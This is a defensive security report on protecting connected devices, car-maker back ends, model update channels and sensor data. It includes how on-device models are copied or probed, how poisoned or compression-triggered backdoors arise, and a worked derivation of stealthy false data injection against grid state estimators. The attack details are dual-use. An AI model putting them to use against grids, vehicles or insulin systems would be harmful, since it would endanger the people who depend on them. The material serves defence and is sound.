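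CISA also advises plants to prioritize signing messages over encrypting them. An attacker who reads a pump's pressure usually does less harm than one who changes it, and encryption can add delay. The receiver can also read signed, unencrypted messages after a certificate expires, so the expiry need not stop the plant. Encryption is still worthwhile where traffic crosses a telephone company's network or a supplier's connection.

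Hospitals have the same problem with old equipment. In a survey of 551 people involved in buying medical devices, nearly 30 per cent said they were using devices that the manufacturer no longer supported, according to TechTarget's *Medical device security improves, but cyberattacks remain pervasive*. The article adds that 44 per cent had such devices with known, unpatched flaws. Because that figure is higher than 30 per cent, it must refer only to respondents with unsupported devices. RunSafe Security, which ran the survey, sells protection for devices like these.

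In Zorz's interview *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it* (2026), Davy Preuveneers of the Belgian university KU Leuven explains why strict login rules are difficult on a hospital ward. Ward computers often stay logged in for an entire shift, and clinicians who can't open a record in an emergency have "break-glass" access, which lets them in immediately and is audited afterwards. CISA wants emergency accounts in plants for the same reason, with short lifespans and close auditing. The login on a ward computer is therefore weak evidence of who is using it. Restricting which machines a patient monitor can exchange data with makes more sense, since nurses never notice that rule.

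### The Contec patient monitor

A patient monitor made by the Chinese company Contec shows why such a rule is useful. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) reported that three versions of the monitor's firmware contained a fixed internet address that belonged to a university and had no connection to a hospital or device maker. On a simulated network, the monitor sent patient details and sensor data to that address as soon as it started. Another function could fetch files from the address and overwrite the monitor's software without checking a signature or recording what had changed. The later of two revised versions that Contec sent CISA still contained this function.

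CISA called this a backdoor, meaning here a hidden way into a device rather than hidden behaviour in a model. In *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?*, the security firm Claroty disagreed after taking a monitor apart. According to Claroty, Contec prints the address in its manual and tells hospitals to assign it to their own monitoring server. On a network set up that way, the data stays in the building. On any other network, the monitor sends it to the public internet, because Contec chose an address not reserved for internal use. Claroty could start the update function only by pressing a button while the monitor was booting, and found no file server at the address.

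Claroty's explanation seems more likely, since a manufacturer trying to hide the address would probably not print it in the manual. The danger is much the same either way, because a computer posing as that address could install its own software on a monitor and fake a patient's vital signs, as Claroty showed in 2022. In both cases, hospitals should disconnect the monitors or block the addresses at the firewall.

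According to FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), Contec's eventual patch removes networking, and the regulator knew of no incidents or injuries. A patched monitor can still warn a nurse at the bedside, but it can't send vital signs to a model that predicts deterioration. A hospital that uses such a model has to replace the monitors or route their traffic only to its own server.

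### Default passwords and weak partitions

In NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), US agencies describe attackers who look for industrial controllers that they can reach from the internet or a poorly separated network, and that run outdated firmware or have default or minimal login protection. The attackers' AI-generated scripts look like legitimate monitoring tools, so a firewall that admits anything resembling monitoring software would also admit the scripts.

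The agencies tell owners to take the controllers off the internet, update them, turn on their passwords and write protection, and accept programming connections only from named engineering computers. Write protection doesn't affect a model that uses the controllers' telemetry, because the program that collects the data only needs to read it. The agencies also ask owners to pass the advice to their contractors, who may have left remote access open without the owner's knowledge.

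On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland, according to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*. Every site had one internet-facing device that served as both firewall and remote-access point, and it accepted logins without a second proof of identity. Energy companies often reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen login may have given access to several. Many farms had divided their networks into segments, but this did not stop the attackers because they had administrator rights on the device that kept the segments apart.

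Behind that device, the attackers found factory passwords. At most of the farms, they used one of them to load corrupted firmware onto the controllers that link the site to the grid operator. These controllers ran four firmware versions. Only the newest could check the signature on an upload, and nobody had turned the check on. Turning it on might not have stopped the attackers, because that version also had a flaw that let attackers bypass the check. Where an operator's computer had its own administrator password, the attackers tried and failed to break it, and left the machine undamaged.

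The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity. CERT Polska says that even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

Its follow-up analysis is more worrying. One wind farm had a cellular router on a private mobile network, managed by the grid operator, that allowed any connected device to reach any other. The attackers used the router to find a controller that still had its default password at a heat and power plant serving about 50,000 people. They spent a week exploring the plant's network, and on 29 December they stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff restored the plant quickly, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

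CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack by this route, but found that the same configuration is common in Poland and believes it is widespread elsewhere. It advises operators to stop devices on a private mobile network from contacting each other, to treat the network as no safer than the internet, and to allow only the connections they need. The advice should also apply to a manufacturer that connects its batteries or vehicle chargers this way.

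### Copying and probing models on devices

A company can keep attackers off its network and still have its model stolen, because it has given every customer a copy. The customer may be the attacker, or may have installed a malicious app. Preuveneers, who designed a phone assistant for people with diabetes in 2008, says the first assumption he would now drop is that the phone can be trusted, because it runs so many other companies' apps.

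The simplest way to steal a model is to copy its file from the app's installer or the phone's storage. If the developer has encrypted the file, the thief can wait until the app decrypts it and read the weights from memory. A thief can also work out the model from its outputs. A model that multiplies 20 inputs by 20 weights and adds a constant has 21 unknown numbers, so 21 well-chosen queries reveal it exactly. A neural network takes far more queries and usually yields only an approximate copy. A cloud service can limit and log queries, but no one does this on a phone the attacker owns. A stolen copy costs the developer its investment and lets an attacker search in private for inputs that fool the model, then use them against other people's devices.

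A membership inference attack tries to find out whether a particular person's record was used to train a model. Membership can itself be sensitive, since if a clinic trained a glucose model only on patients with a rare disease, it reveals the diagnosis. The attacker needs the person's record, or something close to it, to run through the model. Models often make smaller errors on records they trained on, so the attacker treats an unusually small error as a sign of membership.

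Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has records for 100,000 people, of whom 10,000 were in the training data. A loose test flags 60 per cent of members and 20 per cent of the others. That is 6,000 people flagged correctly and 18,000 wrongly, so the test is right only a quarter of the time. A strict test flags 2 per cent of members and 0.1 per cent of the others. That is 200 people flagged correctly and 90 wrongly, so it is right 69 per cent of the time. A developer who measured only average accuracy might release the model, though 200 patients would be in real danger of exposure. Developers should therefore also measure how accurate an attacker's most confident guesses are.

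Encrypting the model file does not prevent this attack, because the attacker can query the model through the app like any other user. Developers can defend against it during training by stopping before the model memorises individual records or by adding noise that limits each person's influence on the model.

Against copying, developers have several options, which differ greatly in cost.

| Protection | What it prevents | What gets past it | Cost |
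|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the model file | Copying it from the installer or from storage | Reading the weights from memory; finding the key inside the app | Slightly slower start |
| Device-bound key, held in the security chip | Moving the encrypted file to another device | Malicious software on the same device | A security chip, and a separately encrypted copy for each device |
| Isolated execution, in a part of the processor closed to the operating system | Reading the weights from memory, even with control of the operating system | Questioning the model; flaws in the isolation; measuring power use or timing | Less memory and speed, so large models may not fit |

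The first two protections need few enough resources to be standard in a phone app. Isolated execution is harder to justify. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 papers from 2019 to 2025 in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* and note that numerous studies have found ways around isolation. Isolation still makes theft harder, so it is worthwhile when the model is valuable and small enough to fit in the isolated environment.

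Small sensors have far fewer options. Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarise an earlier survey of models on microcontrollers, which found that these chips lack the resources for obfuscation, standard connection encryption, or masking, which hides secrets by mixing random numbers into the calculation. The chips can support secure boot and hardware locks that stop anyone reading out the memory. The maker of such a sensor should probably assume that a determined thief will get the model, and keep anything more valuable in the back end.

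The defence papers in the review concentrate on different threats from the attack papers. Half of the defence papers deal with theft of the model as intellectual property, compared with only a quarter of the attack papers. Adversarial attacks, also called evasion, are the subject of about a third of the attack papers but none of the defence papers. Defences against them exist elsewhere in machine learning, such as training on crafted inputs, but there is little evidence of how well they work on a phone or a car whose owner has direct access to the model. An insulin pump or a home battery therefore needs limits on dose or charging power that hold whatever the model outputs.

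## Securing cloud services, data stores and update channels

An attacker who breaks into a manufacturer's back end may reach every device the company has sold, as in the home battery example. Cars provide the best public evidence of how this happens, because researchers have spent years looking for ways into car makers' systems and publishing what they find.

### Where the reported flaws are

Srijita Basu, Miroslaw Staron and three colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology analysed 413 reported flaws in car software. Their study appeared in the *Software Quality Journal* in September 2026, according to Market Business News. They took records for January 2022 to September 2024 from the US National Vulnerability Database and checked them against other security sources. They sorted the flaws by severity, affected software and the development stage where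 the mistake arose, and compared the results with research on 2010 to 2019.

External applications, meaning the phone apps, websites and cloud services connected to a car, had 36.2 per cent of the flaws (about 150). Chips and embedded software had 23.5 per cent (about 97), and telematics systems, which collect and transmit data about the car, had 14.8 per cent (about 61), according to a Russian-language summary of the study. New Atlas' *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* reports that the share in external applications was nearly three times as high as in the earlier research, and that about 45 per cent of all the flaws were rated "high" in severity and another 16 per cent "critical".

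These figures count database entries for weaknesses that someone might be able to exploit, not hacked cars. Sözcü's *Sürücülerin her gün farkında olmadan kullandığı özellik* reports that only 17 automotive flaws from the period were in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. According to TRT Haber's *Arabanızın en büyük güvenlik zafiyeti beklenmedik bir yerde olabilir*, Basu says the study can't determine what proportion of cars is open to attack.

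Whether an attack succeeds can depend on how the system is set up. Help Net Security's *The automotive software vulnerabilities hiding in your dashboard* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which researchers at Télécom SudParis in France ran the same attack on three car operating systems. The attack knocked out a service on Red Hat's system and on Tesla's but failed on Android Automotive, probably because Android changes the port numbers its services use. The severity score was the same in all three cases.

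The shares are also uncertain. Researchers may have started looking harder at apps and websites. But vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in products that customers install, and a company that fixes a flaw in its own server often has no reason to file an entry. The study may therefore undercount flaws in the back end, where a single mistake can expose a whole fleet.

### How researchers got into car makers' back ends

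Car makers usually run an identity server, which checks passwords and identifies logged-in customers to other services. In November 2026, security researchers Shubham Shah and Sam Curry described taking over customer accounts at two car brands through such servers. Both brands used OpenIDM, software from ForgeRock, which now belongs to Ping Identity. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars*, an administration console on the servers still accepted the default password in the documentation.

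The console was behind a web application firewall, which filters requests to a website, but the researchers bypassed it and ran their own code on the servers. They changed the email address and password on a test account, logged in through the ordinary app, and unlocked and started the car with its owner present. They could have done the same to any customer on those servers. The owner would probably not have noticed, because changing the password did not log out the owner's app, according to Cybernews' *Two carmakers breached with “admin” password*. Both brands fixed the problem about two hours after the report.

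Ping Identity tells its customers to remove this console or change its password, and warns that the console's login is separate from the rest of the product. A company could therefore require a second proof of identity from every administrator of the main system and still leave the console open.

Shah also found a way into one brand's Australian system, starting from a car's number plate. The developers had left an administrator's login in the Android app that customers download, according to iTnews' *Admin creds left in carmaker app opened doors to vehicles*. The login was meant for a staging environment, a test copy of the system, but it also worked on the live one. iTnews describes one carmaker with two brands, whereas Infosecurity Magazine refers to two automakers, which would mean that separate companies made the same mistake in the same product.

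*Hacking Subaru* describes how Curry tested Subaru's customer app in November 2024, found it well protected, and asked Shah to help him look for employee websites. They found an administration panel on the open internet. Its password-reset function never checked that a request came from the account's owner, so anyone who knew an employee's email address could take over the account. The panel also asked for a second proof of identity, but only the page in the browser enforced this, so the server responded normally once the researchers removed the prompt from the page.

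The employee's account gave access to connected Subarus in the United States, Canada and Japan. Curry looked up his mother's car by her surname and postcode and got about 1,600 locations from the previous year, accurate to within five metres. The panel could also add authorised users to a car. With a friend's consent, the researchers added themselves to her car and unlocked it, and she received no notification. Subaru repaired the panel within 24 hours of the report and found no malicious use, but Curry points out that employees had this access as a normal part of their work, so an employee looking up a stranger would not have set off an alarm either.

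Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, got further into the vehicle in an audit of an unnamed car maker, presented in 2025. IT-Online reports that the auditors began with a flaw in a contractor's public wiki, which gave them a list of users and scrambled passwords, some weak enough to guess. Those passwords opened the contractor's issue tracker, where staff had stored details of the car maker's telematics servers, including another password file. A misconfigured firewall also exposed the car maker's internal servers. The auditors logged in to one with a password they already had and found a second contractor's credentials, which gave them full control of the telematics system.

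The auditors used that system's firmware update command to load modified firmware onto a car's telematics control unit, the computer that handles its outside connection. From there they reached the internal network that links the engine and transmission. According to Kaspersky, an attacker could have shifted gears or switched off the engine while the car was moving. This is far more dangerous than the Subaru and OpenIDM findings, which involved only functions that an owner's app also has.

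Dealer systems give attackers another way in. *Unexpected Connections*, a 2025 talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, covered flaws in a car maker's dealer platform that let outsiders create a national administrator account. Attackers can also start from the car. *From a TCU to Corporate Domain Admin*, by the security firm Pen Test Partners, describes how the firm started with a telematics unit and gained administrator rights over a company's office network, even though the unit connected through a private mobile network.

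### A data store open to the internet

An attacker who only reads stored data can still do lasting harm. In December 2024 researchers revealed that location data from around 800,000 Volkswagen Group electric cars had been accessible online. Anyone who found unprotected credentials for Amazon's cloud service could have read it, according to New Atlas. The records included GPS positions, email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses, and specialists found the problem after a tip-off, according to a Ukrainian-language report. The group closed the gap, and nobody has confirmed any criminal use of the data.

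Encrypting a data store gives little protection when credentials leak, because the cloud service decrypts the records for anyone who presents valid credentials. Volkswagen could replace the credentials, but it could not have made drivers' past journeys secret again if someone had copied the data.

### Separating readings from commands

Subaru's panel let users look up where a car had been and hand over control of it, and few employees need both rights. The delivery company from earlier sections could divide these rights in its own back end as follows.

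| Account | May read | May write | May command cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry server | Nothing in the data store | New readings to the broker | No |
| Storage program | Readings from the broker | The data store | No |
| Training job | Charging records without drivers' names | Candidate models | No |
| Live battery model | Recent charging readings | Recommendations | No |
| Workshop staff | Records of cars booked in for repair | Repair notes | No |
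| Command service | Approved recommendations | A log of every command | Yes, charging speed only |

An attacker who takes over one of these accounts gets only the rights in that account's row of the table. An attacker in the training job could still corrupt a model, and a false recommendation could still reach the command service, so that service also needs fixed limits, which a later section covers. The server has to enforce the table on every request, because checks left to the browser can be bypassed, as they were in Subaru's panel.

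A customer's app is harder to divide, because the owner expects it to show the car's position and unlock the doors. The company can instead add checks to the riskier actions. Unlocking could require a signature from a key stored in the owner's phone, so that resetting the account password is not enough to unlock the car. Changing the account's email address could end every session and send a message to the old address. Adding a second driver could require confirmation on the car's screen.

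### Administrators, contractors and brokers

Support staff need to open customers' records, but the company can limit how many each account opens per day. In an invented example, an employee handles about 40 customers a day and the server allows each account 100 records a day. A thief with one stolen account would then need 8,000 days, almost 22 years, to copy 800,000 records. The limit does little to stop a stalker who works in customer support and needs only one record, so the panel should also require an open support case, record each lookup and tell customers when someone views their location.

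Kaspersky advises contractors to put their web services behind a private network connection, require two-factor authentication and encrypt sensitive data. It tells the car maker to run services with as few rights as possible, disable password logins to servers, and let the vehicle network connect only to listed systems. Each contractor should have its own account that expires with the contract, and test and live systems should never accept the same login. Staff can keep passwords in a dedicated vault instead of an issue tracker, and an automatic search of each app before release would have a good chance of finding an administrator's login left in it by mistake.

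The message broker can easily become a weak point between well-protected systems. Kafka, the broker Tesla recommends, does not require programs to log in unless the operator configures it to. Without that step, any program that can reach the broker may be able to read the whole fleet's telemetry or add false readings. The operator should give each program its own credentials and restrict which queues it can read or write. Commands should go in a queue that only the command service can write to.

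The server should identify each car by the key it used to authenticate when it connected, and reject any message that names a different car. If the server instead takes the car's identity from a field inside the message, a driver with one genuine car can send readings in the name of every other car.

### Keeping less data for less time

Curry found about 1,600 locations for one car because Subaru had kept a year of them. A 30-day retention limit, one of the few controls that still works after all the others have failed, would have reduced that to roughly 130.

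The delivery company can't delete everything after a month, since batteries wear out over years, but it doesn't need every reading. A signal that a car sends every 500 milliseconds produces about 63 million values a year, whereas a model of battery wear may need only a few figures for each charging session. The company could calculate those figures, keep them for years, and delete the detailed readings after a few weeks. It has to apply the same time limit to the broker, the backups and the copies that data scientists made for experiments, or the old readings will remain there.

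Replacing owners' names with code numbers also helps if the list linking the two is kept in a separate system with separate credentials. Location data still isn't anonymous, because the place where a car spends every night usually identifies its owner.

### Protecting the inference server

An inference server runs the trained model for the whole fleet. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that an attacker with access to such a system will often find ordinary hacking more practical than crafting inputs that fool the model. The attacker can change the weights, slow the server or flood its users with false alarms.

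Attackers can break into a server through a model file, because some common file formats can contain program code that runs as soon as the server loads the model. Researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the sharing platform Hugging Face in early 2024, and others were still being found a year later. Smith and Ingram recommend checking where a model came from, scanning it, testing it on an isolated machine and turning on the safe loading options that many AI libraries offer. A format that can hold only numbers protects better, because there is no code to run.

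Support for old files can undermine safe loading. Keras, a widely used AI library, introduced a safe mode for loading models, but it loaded models from older versions with the older, vulnerable code, so an attacker could label a malicious file as an old one. Supporting software needs checking too. In late 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, another AI library. The standard installation tool preferred the malicious package, which collected usernames and files from the machines that installed it. Operators can avoid this by specifying the exact version and hash of each component.

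An operator should also keep the inference server off the public internet, require every program that queries it to log in, and limit the number and size of requests so that one caller can't use up its capacity. The server doesn't need general internet access of its own, and blocking that access makes it much harder for a hidden program to send data out. The server's request logs contain the same readings as the data store, so they need the same access rules and deletion date.

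### Following a model update to the device

Suppose a manufacturer wants to send a new charging model to 100,000 home batteries. It trained the model in full precision, then rounded the weights so that the model would fit on each battery's small computer. Smith and Ingram describe research in which attackers exploited this kind of rounding to make a model's behaviour change only after compression. The manufacturer should therefore run its final tests on the compressed file, which is the one the batteries will use.

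Next it writes a manifest, a short file that lists the model's hash, its version number, the types of battery it suits and an expiry date. A signing service computes a signature *s* = Sign(*k*, *m*), where *m* is the manifest and *k* is a private key. The key should stay inside a hardware module that signs only after two people have approved the release, and it should never be stored on the server that distributes the files. An attacker who takes over that server can then withhold updates but cannot forge them.

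The battery checks the signature with a public key that its secure boot protects. It computes the hash of the downloaded model, compares it with the manifest, and confirms that the model suits its hardware. If these checks pass, it loads the model into a second storage slot, alongside the old model, and tests it on a few stored readings with known answers. If the test fails, the battery keeps using the old model. These checks show that the manufacturer approved the file, but not that the model is good, because the manufacturer may have unknowingly trained it on poisoned data.

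Staged release limits the harm from a bad model with a valid signature. If the manufacturer sends the model to 1,000 randomly chosen batteries first, a fault that affects one battery in 500 has an 86 per cent chance of appearing at least once. A fault that affects one in 10,000 has about a 10 per cent chance, though it would later affect around ten batteries in the full fleet. A backdoor may not appear at any stage, because the attacker can wait until every battery has the model before using the trigger. The signed manifest should name the batteries in each stage so that an attacker with access to the distribution server cannot skip to the last one.

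A counter like the one that secure boot uses stops an attacker from reinstalling an old model with a known weakness. It holds the highest version number the battery has accepted, and it can't go down. A manufacturer that needs to return to an earlier model, as a later section describes, signs the old weights again under a higher number. The expiry date guards against an attacker who blocks all updates. A battery with an expired manifest should report the problem and use cautious settings rather than switch off, because otherwise an attacker could easily disable the fleet by blocking updates.

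### If someone steals the signing key

Someone who steals the signing key can produce updates that every battery accepts as genuine. To deliver them, the thief still needs control of the distribution server, a position on the network or physical access to the batteries. The manufacturer should therefore put the key and the server under different administrators, because signature checks on the devices won't stop an attacker who has both.

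A stolen signing key is difficult to replace if it is the only one. The manufacturer would have to use it to sign a message telling the batteries to trust a new key, and the thief could send such a message first and lock the manufacturer out. Careful manufacturers therefore keep a root key offline and use it only to authorise and revoke signing keys. They can also require signatures from any two of three keys. For example, if each key had an independent 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least two would be about 0.03 per cent. The thefts are independent only if different people hold the keys in different places.

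A thief who has stolen the signing key can also abuse the protection against old versions by signing a malicious model with the highest version number the counter allows. The batteries would then reject every later update because its number would be lower. The process for replacing a key should therefore let the root key reset the counter. Batteries that are offline will keep trusting the stolen key until they reconnect. Some older devices have the public key fixed in the hardware and may need a technician's visit or a new circuit board.

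Uptane, an open design for updating cars, uses two sets of keys. One set is kept offline and used to sign a record of each genuine file. The other is kept on a connected server and used to sign instructions for which file each car should install. A car accepts an update only if it matches both the record and the instructions, so an attacker who steals the server's keys can choose among genuine files but can't add a malicious one.

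### Hiding data from the cloud operator

So far the operator's own servers have been able to read everything they process. Confidential computing aims to prevent this with processors that encrypt data in memory and isolate it from the rest of the machine, including the cloud company's management software. The processor holds the encryption keys, and attestation lets a device check which program will receive its data before sending any.

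Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for the phone. The phone receives public keys and attestation evidence from a group of servers and checks that their software appears in a public log of releases. It then encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address. The server computes the answer and deletes the request, and Apple has given its staff no way to log in and view requests. Outside researchers can inspect the published software, which matters because attestation shows only which program is running, not whether it handles data as promised.

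Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models for features on Pixel phones. It combines Google's AI chips with AMD processors that encrypt their memory, and the phone checks the servers before opening an encrypted connection. Google says even its own engineers can't see the data.

Both services have to trust the hardware. In autumn 2025, several university teams showed that someone with physical access could undermine the processors most cloud companies use by putting a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. One team, from KU Leuven and British universities, spent about 50 dollars on a board that redirected protected data to places the attacker could reach. Another, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, used less than 1,000 dollars of equipment to watch the encrypted traffic on newer memory.

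The second method works because these processors encrypt the same value at the same memory address the same way every time. An observer can't read the values, but can see when one repeats and infer from the pattern what the processor is doing. The researchers used these patterns to work out attestation keys. With such a key, an attacker can make a fake server look genuine, and a phone or car that trusts it will send its data there.

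Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop attackers who can physically tamper with the machine, and AMD planned no fix. Processors could vary the encryption each time they write to memory and check that nobody has replaced its contents. Intel's earlier designs did so, but only for a small protected area. Extending these protections to the hundreds of gigabytes that a large AI model occupies would slow processing considerably and use a good deal of memory, which gives the companies a technical reason for their position.

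Cloud customers therefore still depend on the company that secures the data center. The physical attacks are less dangerous than a back-end breach because someone has to open a server, but an attestation key stolen from one server could be used far beyond it. Operators can reduce the damage by accepting attestation evidence only from servers they have recorded, and by distributing requests so that an attacker can't steer a chosen person's data to a particular server. Apple designed its service to distribute requests this way.

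Confidential computing improves security for a hospital that runs a glucose model on rented servers, because it protects the readings from the cloud company's administrators and from anyone who takes over their accounts remotely. It would not have protected Subaru's customers, because the administration panel was an authorised program that returned readable locations to whoever was logged in.

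## Checking that sensor readings are true

A manufacturer recently recalled glucose sensors from one production line because they gave falsely low readings. Users' blood glucose stayed too high for days without anyone noticing, and the reports linked to the fault included 736 severe adverse events and 7 deaths (Bird, Mohan and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*). Digital signatures and encryption would not have helped, because the sensors were genuine and their readings were wrong before they were sent.

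Deliberate tampering can get past a signature too, as with the driver who interferes with a charging sensor before the car signs the reading. Someone who controls a server can also alter readings after the server has checked their signatures. *Deceiving Flexibility* (2026) models an attacker who breaks into the back ends of some electric car makers and changes the battery levels the cars reported. Grid operators then misjudge how much power parked cars could supply or absorb. If each reading reached the grid operator with the car's own signature, the operator could detect this change but would still miss the driver's tampering.

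Monitoring network traffic also doesn't reliably catch false sensor readings. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on real traffic from electrical substations. The detector used only information such as message types and timing. It caught 87 to 98 per cent of attacks that changed the structure of the traffic, but only 11 to 35 per cent of those that changed the values inside messages.

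False data injection is an attack that alters sensor readings so that a system miscalculates the state of the physical world. To detect it, an operator has to compare each reading with other information that should agree with it. Electricity grids are the best-studied case, because control rooms already made such comparisons to find broken meters.

### How a control room checks its meters

Operators of a transmission grid need to know the voltage angle at each bus, a point where power lines meet. Differences between these angles largely determine how much power flows along each line. Meters measure the power, and a program called a state estimator uses the readings to estimate the angles. Grids have more meters than unknown angles, so the program can check the readings against each other.

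Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, analysed a simplified version of this calculation:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* is the list of *m* meter readings, *x* is the list of *n* unknown angles and *e* is the list of meter errors. *H* is a table of fixed numbers with one row per meter and one column per angle. Its values depend on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties.

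The estimator looks for the angles *x̂* that fit the readings best. It minimises the sum of the squared differences between *z* and *Hx̂*, giving more weight to more accurate meters. This method is called least squares, and its solution is:

*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*

*W* contains the weights, and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The remaining differences, *z* − *Hx̂*, are the residuals. A broken meter usually disagrees with the others and makes the residuals large, so the program raises an alarm when their combined size passes a threshold.

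The operator sets the threshold by choosing a false-alarm rate. If meter errors follow a bell curve, and the program scales each residual by its meter's typical error, the sum of squares follows a known distribution that depends only on *m* − *n*. At a 1 per cent rate, a program that runs every five minutes would raise about three false alarms a day.

### An attack that leaves the residuals unchanged

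An attacker who can alter meters adds a list of false amounts *a* to the readings. Liu and colleagues showed that the alarm is useless if the attacker chooses *a* = *Hc*, where *c* is any list of errors in the angles. The estimator then computes:

(*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*W*(*z* + *Hc*) = *x̂* + *c*

The estimate moves by exactly the error that the attacker chose. The new residuals are:

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

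The check detects only readings that don't fit together. The false readings describe a state that the grid could really be in, so the differences between the readings and the values calculated from the grid's estimated state are the same as before the attack. If the original readings passed the check, the false ones pass too.

For example, suppose three equally accurate meters measure the power on one line and read 100, 101 and 99 megawatts, with a typical error of 1 megawatt. There is one unknown, so *H* is a column of three ones and the least-squares estimate is the average. With three readings and one unknown, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent gives a threshold of about 9.2 for the squared residual.

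| Situation | Readings | Estimate | Squared residual | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest readings | 100, 101, 99 | 100 | 2 | No |
| Attacker raises the first meter by 10 | 110, 101, 99 | 103.3 | 68.7 | Yes |
| Attacker raises all three by 10 | 110, 111, 109 | 110 | 2 | No |
| Third meter protected, others raised by 10 | 110, 111, 99 | 106.7 | 88.7 | Yes |
| Third meter protected, others raised by 2 | 102, 103, 99 | 101.3 | 8.7 | No |

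The attack on all three meters is *a* = *Hc* with *c* = 10. If the attacker can't change the third meter, the third entry of *a* must be zero. That entry equals *c*, so *c* must also be zero, and no perfectly hidden attack exists.

Protecting one meter is not enough by itself. In the fourth row, the protected meter has the largest residual because the two false readings pull the estimate toward them. Grid software has traditionally removed the reading with the largest residual and repeated the check. Here it would remove the only true reading, and the two false ones would then agree almost perfectly. The operator therefore has to mark the protected meter as one the software must not discard.

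The last row shows that small false readings still pass the check, because it has to tolerate ordinary meter errors. In a longer version of their paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) found that attackers can use this tolerance to do more damage, especially in large grids.

### What larger grids need

A real grid has many unknowns, so protecting one meter is not nearly enough. In a standard test model with 300 buses and 1,122 readings, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker needed to alter only four meters to shift at least one angle unnoticed. This is possible where a bus connects to the grid by a single line, because its angle affects only the flow readings at the two ends of that line and the power readings at the two buses the line joins. To put a chosen error into one particular angle, the attacker needed to alter about 10 meters in most cases.

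Bobba, Rogers and colleagues (2010) proved in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* that protecting a basic set of meters is both necessary and sufficient to rule out false data injection attacks. A basic set has just enough meters to determine every voltage angle, so it contains as many meters as there are unknown angles.

In *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems*, Dán and Sandberg calculated that protecting 13 of the 54 meters is enough to prevent stealth attacks on a test grid with 14 buses. Operators can instead protect the units that collect all the readings at a substation. Protecting four of these units was enough for the same grid, and 34 of 118 for a larger one. The larger grid remained fairly easy to attack until its protection was almost complete, so an operator who stops halfway gets much less than half the benefit.

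In practice the attacker faces obstacles too. Liu and colleagues point out that *H* changes often, as crews take lines out for maintenance, and that the current version is normally available only in the control center. Many meters are inside guarded substations, and experienced staff may notice a strange result. Real grids also follow nonlinear equations, so an attack designed with the simplified linear version may leave visible residuals. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) calls this an advantage for operators that disappears if the attacker knows the estimated state.

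Recent research has weakened the argument that attackers lack the knowledge to falsify readings undetected. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) trained a neural network on past readings and built the general form of the power equations into it, but did not give it the layout or line data of the particular grid. The network could produce false readings consistent enough to pass residual checks on simulated grids of 14 to 200 buses. Years of old readings in a poorly protected data store could therefore help an attacker falsify new ones.

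The attacker still needs write access to the right meters. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) points out that false values have to agree with the readings the attacker can't change, and that studies ignoring this can overstate the danger.

Defenders are adding information that the residual check doesn't use. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) uses the grid's known layout, because an attacker and a detector that learn from the same readings learn much the same patterns. Hoque and colleagues compared two other tests on a simulated 118-bus grid. One predicts the next estimate from the recent trend and checks for unexpected differences, so an attacker can avoid it by changing the readings slowly. The other learns which combinations of angles occur in normal operation, so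 it works regardless of how fast the attacker changes the readings.

With both tests set to a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the second test caught every attack that shifted an angle by at least 0.05 degrees per step. At 0.02 degrees per step, it caught 48 per cent of attacks and the trend test caught 14 per cent. An attack at that slower rate still shifts the angle by a full degree after 50 steps. An attacker whose false state resembles normal operation can get past the second test as well.

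### False glucose readings and insulin doses

A grid operator can compare readings from many meters, but an insulin pump usually has only one glucose sensor. With one reading and one unknown, the estimate always equals the reading and the residual is always zero, even when the reading is false.

Bird and colleagues built a rig to test what happens when such a reading is false. Two pumps mixed a glucose solution with a salt solution and pushed the mixture past a commercial glucose sensor in a small 3D-printed chamber. The rig adjusted the mixture every minute to match the blood glucose of a simulated patient. The sensor's readings went through a phone to OpenAPS, an open-source program that calculates insulin doses, and each dose fed back into the simulated patient.

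For part of the run, a phone app that the researchers had written replaced the sensor's values with higher ones. The average gap between the reported and true glucose rose from 3.6 to 18.8 per cent. OpenAPS then recommended more insulin than the patient needed, with a spike about 100 minutes into the run. The paper does not give the increase in units of insulin.

The average error would not necessarily have worried anyone, because it stayed below the 20 per cent that Bird and colleagues use as the limit for acceptable sensor accuracy. During gaps in the attack, the true values came through and the reported glucose dropped abruptly. Sensors often shut down after rapid or strange changes like these, but this one kept working. The researchers reported the flaw to the sensor's manufacturer.

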